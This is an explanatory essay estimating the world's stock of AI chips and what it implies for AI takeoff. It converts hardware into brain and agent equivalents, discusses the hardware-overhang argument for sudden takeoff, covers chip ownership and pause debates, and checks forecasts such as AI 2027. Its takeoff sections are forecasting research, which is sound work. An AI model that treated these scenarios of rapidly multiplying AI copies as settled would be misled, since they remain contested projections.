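AI Impacts' best guess for all GPUs in early 2023 was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. Epoch AI's table makes it possible to work out how much of that was in Nvidia's AI chips. From the end of January 2022 to March 2023, Nvidia sold about 819,000 A100s and A800s (the A800 is the A100's version for China) and 103,000 H100s and H800s. At 32 bits, Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 67 trillion:

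$$819{,}000 \times 1.95 \times 10^{13} + 103{,}000 \times 6.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

That is 0.6% of AI Impacts' best guess and 1.6% of its lower bound. The sum leaves out chips sold before 2022, including A100s from 2020 and 2021. Even if those earlier chips had five times as much capacity as the ones counted, the total would be under 4% of the best guess.

The two estimates are compatible. Nearly all of AI Impacts' total must come from the gaming cards, laptops and phones that Epoch AI doesn't count, and measuring at 32 bits favours those devices over AI chips.

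The two estimates do conflict on TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs Broadcom shipped from November 2022 to March 2023 had about 39,000 H100e, or 7.7 × 10^19 operations per second at 8 bits. Halving that figure, as a cautious conversion to 16 bits, still gives more than AI Impacts' best guess of 2.9 × 10^19 for all of Google's TPUs. AI Impacts had extrapolated from a single data centre in Oklahoma and probably missed a large part of Google's stock. The difference hardly affects AI Impacts' overall total, but it affects any estimate of how much hardware was available for AI at the time, because TPUs were a far larger share of AI chips than of that total.

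## How many human brains does the hardware equal, and what follows for AI takeoff?

To express the world's hardware in human minds, divide its computing capacity by the FLOP/s needed to do the work of one brain:

$$\text{minds} = \frac{\text{computing capacity}}{\text{FLOP/s per brain}}$$

The formula assumes software as efficient as the brain. AI Impacts applied it to its 2015 range for the capacity of all computers. The estimates it found of the brain's computing power ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18. At the median, the world's computers could have run 200 to 1,500 minds. That number rises to about 50 million with the lowest brain estimate and the top of the hardware range, and falls below one with the highest brain estimate.

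### How much computing does a brain need?

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

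Carlsmith relied most on estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. These suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. Another method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up the compute those systems use to the whole brain. Carlsmith took the results as weak evidence that the 10^13 to 10^17 range isn't much too low. A third method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. Carlsmith also discussed estimates based on communication within the brain, but hadn't vetted them.

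The table applies these figures to AI Impacts' range for 2015, Epoch AI's 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 (4 × 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits), and a rough extrapolation of 53 million H100e for the end of 2026.

| FLOP/s per brain | All computers, end of 2015 | AI chips sold by end of 2025 | AI chips sold by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 7 to 50 million | 1.3 billion | 3.5 billion |
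| 10^15 | 0.2 to 1.5 million | 40 million | 105 million |
| 10^18 | 200 to 1,500 | 40,000 | 105,000 |
| 10^21 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 40 | 105 |

The estimate of the brain's computing power is by far the less certain input. Known discrepancies in Epoch AI's chip counts come to about 10% of the total, and counting at 16 bits instead of 8 would halve the last two columns. But the number of brain equivalents differs 10,000-fold between the two ends of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. Hardware that grows 2.5-fold a year takes ten years to grow that much.

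Carlsmith's figure also covers only arithmetic, on the assumption that the chips have all the memory and communication they need. Carlsmith notes that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connection strengths in a brain simulation. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, one H100 is fast enough for two brains, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing those connection strengths would take 125,000 H100s. By that measure, 20 million H100s could hold only 160 brains. Software that didn't copy the brain's wiring might need far less memory. The open language model Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and hundreds of users can share one copy.

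### Counting agents instead of brains

Now that AI agents do real work, researchers can count how many agents the chips can run instead of comparing the chips to brains. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start with projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. They work out how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

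This hardware could run roughly 33 to 167 million agents nonstop on the most capable models. Each would work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more efficient, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

The number of tokens (short pieces of text) that chips can produce depends as much on the task as on the model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, could have produced 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in long agentic tasks, output falls to 500 million tokens per second. If every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, that is enough for at most 570 million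 simultaneous sessions with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one.

These counts are more useful than brain-equivalents for predicting what existing models could do, but an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of an employee's. In November 2026 Kelly Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees. Agents can also work much faster than people, so treating the hours as equal can either overstate or understate what the models could do.

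*Counting AGIs* points out that if an agent did match a typical worker, a hundred million of them would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, while a small number would leave the world almost unchanged.

### The hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software for them. A great many such systems could then be running soon after the first. Takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would therefore be fast.

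*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) developed the argument in response to forecasts that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains the reasoning. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will already be well past the level required, so the developers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger ones. So AI that arrives late because the software was hard should bring a more sudden takeoff.

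In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the term "computing overhang" and expected that copied AIs could quickly outnumber people. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would not be enough for that, because running more than 8 billion minds on them would leave each mind at most 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power that AI Impacts found. But far fewer than 8 billion minds would still be a very large research workforce.

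Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also argues that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. A commenter on the guide objected that if hardware is cheap and useful, the developers will probably have bought plenty of it before their AI reaches human level. Another replied that an AI's ability to use the extra resources might jump suddenly, but added that this jump would itself need explaining.

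The objection has held up well. Companies bought most of today's AI chips to train and run AI that was below human level, whereas in the 2010 argument, hardware kept improving while AI progress was stalled for lack of an insight.

But Sandberg's expectation of few copies in the hardware-limited case fits modern AI badly, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^19 operations to train and takes 10^10 to classify one image. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Hardware that did this in 100 days would sustain 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to run 58,000 minds that each need 10^15 FLOP/s. A developer that could barely afford to train the first human-level AI could therefore still run many copies on the same machines.

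Those copies might not speed up research in proportion to their number. Sandberg thought software might be slow to arrive because some research steps have to wait for the results of others, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten. These bottlenecks would also limit a large population of AI researchers. Running each copy faster would speed up its thinking, but not experiments that take a fixed time. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains in capability.

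### Who has the chips?

Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025:

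| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI used about 11% of the estimated 16 million H100e in operation, and the five together used 38%. The rest did other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media or running models from smaller developers.

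If OpenAI had built a human-level AI at that point and obtained every running AI chip in the world, its capacity would have grown ninefold, which is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computing power. But at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, OpenAI's existing chips could already have run about 3.4 million minds. Concentrated ownership limits how much further one developer could expand, but it doesn't prevent a large overhang inside a single company.

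Those chips were also already in use. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and training, so running millions of new AIs would have meant giving up other work. Capacity elsewhere was scarce too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Still, a developer can get many more chips quickly if it will pay enough. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Its spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates nearly $10 billion for the third. Its capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending because prices were rising. But Anthropic achieved this growth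 with AI that falls short of a human employee in many respects, and a developer with much better AI could presumably outbid more of the current users.

The location of the chips may also matter if governments intervene. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

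Some opponents of pausing AI development have used the overhang argument. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap once it ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that takeoff is likely to be slower if advanced AI comes sooner, because there will be less of a compute overhang.

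A pause on training might also reduce demand for chips, so the size of the hardware build-up would depend on sales. Suppose a two-year pause had begun at the end of 2025, with 20 million H100e sold. If sales had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total at the end of the pause would be about 135 million, nearly seven times the total at the start. If sales had stayed at the level of the last quarter of 2025, it would be 56 million. If sales had stopped, it would still be 20 million.

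A pause that applied only to training probably wouldn't reduce demand for chips much. Serving customers already takes about half of OpenAI's computing, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Companies would have good reason to keep buying chips to serve existing models, at least until customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving. The reply is stronger against a pause that also restricts the use of AI or the production of chips.

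Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving computing away from research on new capabilities. In their example, this research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Chip sales could continue much as before, but a company that left the agreement could more than triple the computing it uses for capabilities research overnight.

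Without a pause, though, most of the same chips would exist, and companies would already have used them to train more capable AI. A pause makes the eventual progress more sudden but also delays it. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra time. In 2010 Sandberg mentioned that deliberately slowing Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) would avoid the build-up, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

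### How takeoff forecasts use the stock

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, models takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. The model combines the amount of hardware and the efficiency of software into "effective compute". With more effective compute, developers can train more capable AI, which takes over part of the research on chips and software and speeds up progress in both.

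In this model, the stock of chips limits both the size of training runs and the number of AI workers. A developer can expand quickly at first by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once its share is large, it has to wait for factories to make more.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the stock directly for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Dean expected it to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The unit is close enough to Epoch AI's for a comparison:

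| End of year | Dean's stock, H100e | Epoch AI's cumulative sales, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million (forecast) | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million (forecast) | about 53 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million (forecast) | about 135 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's starting point was probably too high, though Epoch AI's data leave out older chips, which explains some of the gap. The forecast for 2025 was slightly too low. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than Dean forecast.

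Dean also expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, reaching 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, to 1.74 million H100e. Two more years of growth at Dean's rate would bring it to 20 million, so this part of the forecast is also on track.

The number of AIs is much less certain. In the scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. If the company has 20 million H100e, each AI would use about 5 × 10^13 operations per second when running at human speed, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. Dean calculated the number of AIs from memory bandwidth and assumed specialised chips, so this conversion is only a rough check. But if each AI needed 10^15 operations per second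 at human speed, the same computing would run about 50,000 AIs instead of a million. Unlike Dean's forecast of the chip stock, this calculation depends on AI 2027's predictions about capabilities.

Dean gives a much larger share of computing, 35%, to the AIs' experiments. Even with a million AI researchers, the company in the scenario would have to choose which experiments to run.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work but projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It still projects that the stock will grow more than tenfold between early 2026 and 2031. That figure is measured in gigawatts of power, so it excludes the gains from more efficient chips.

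### How long can training runs outgrow the stock?

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4-fold to 6-fold. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of it doubles every year:

$$\text{share after } n \text{ years} = \text{share now} \times \left(\frac{5}{2.5}\right)^n$$

A single training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training, as Dean assumes, and use 16-bit numbers, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could have done Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in about a day. Spread over 100 days, the same run would use about 1% of them. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in six to seven years.

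The practical limit comes much sooner, because no company can put all the world's chips into one training run. In Dean's forecast, the leading company has up to 20% of the stock and uses about 20% of that for training, or 4% of the world's total. If a run's share of the stock doubled every year, it would go from 1% to 4% in two years. After that, the company could move chips to training from serving customers and running experiments, or gain a larger share of the world's total. Neither can continue indefinitely, so in the long run training can grow only as fast as the stock.

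A developer's total computing faces the same limit. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing, and their use grows 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold. They would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they couldn't increase their share, keeping up 4-fold growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as chips improved. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's gross world product. According to the essay, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.
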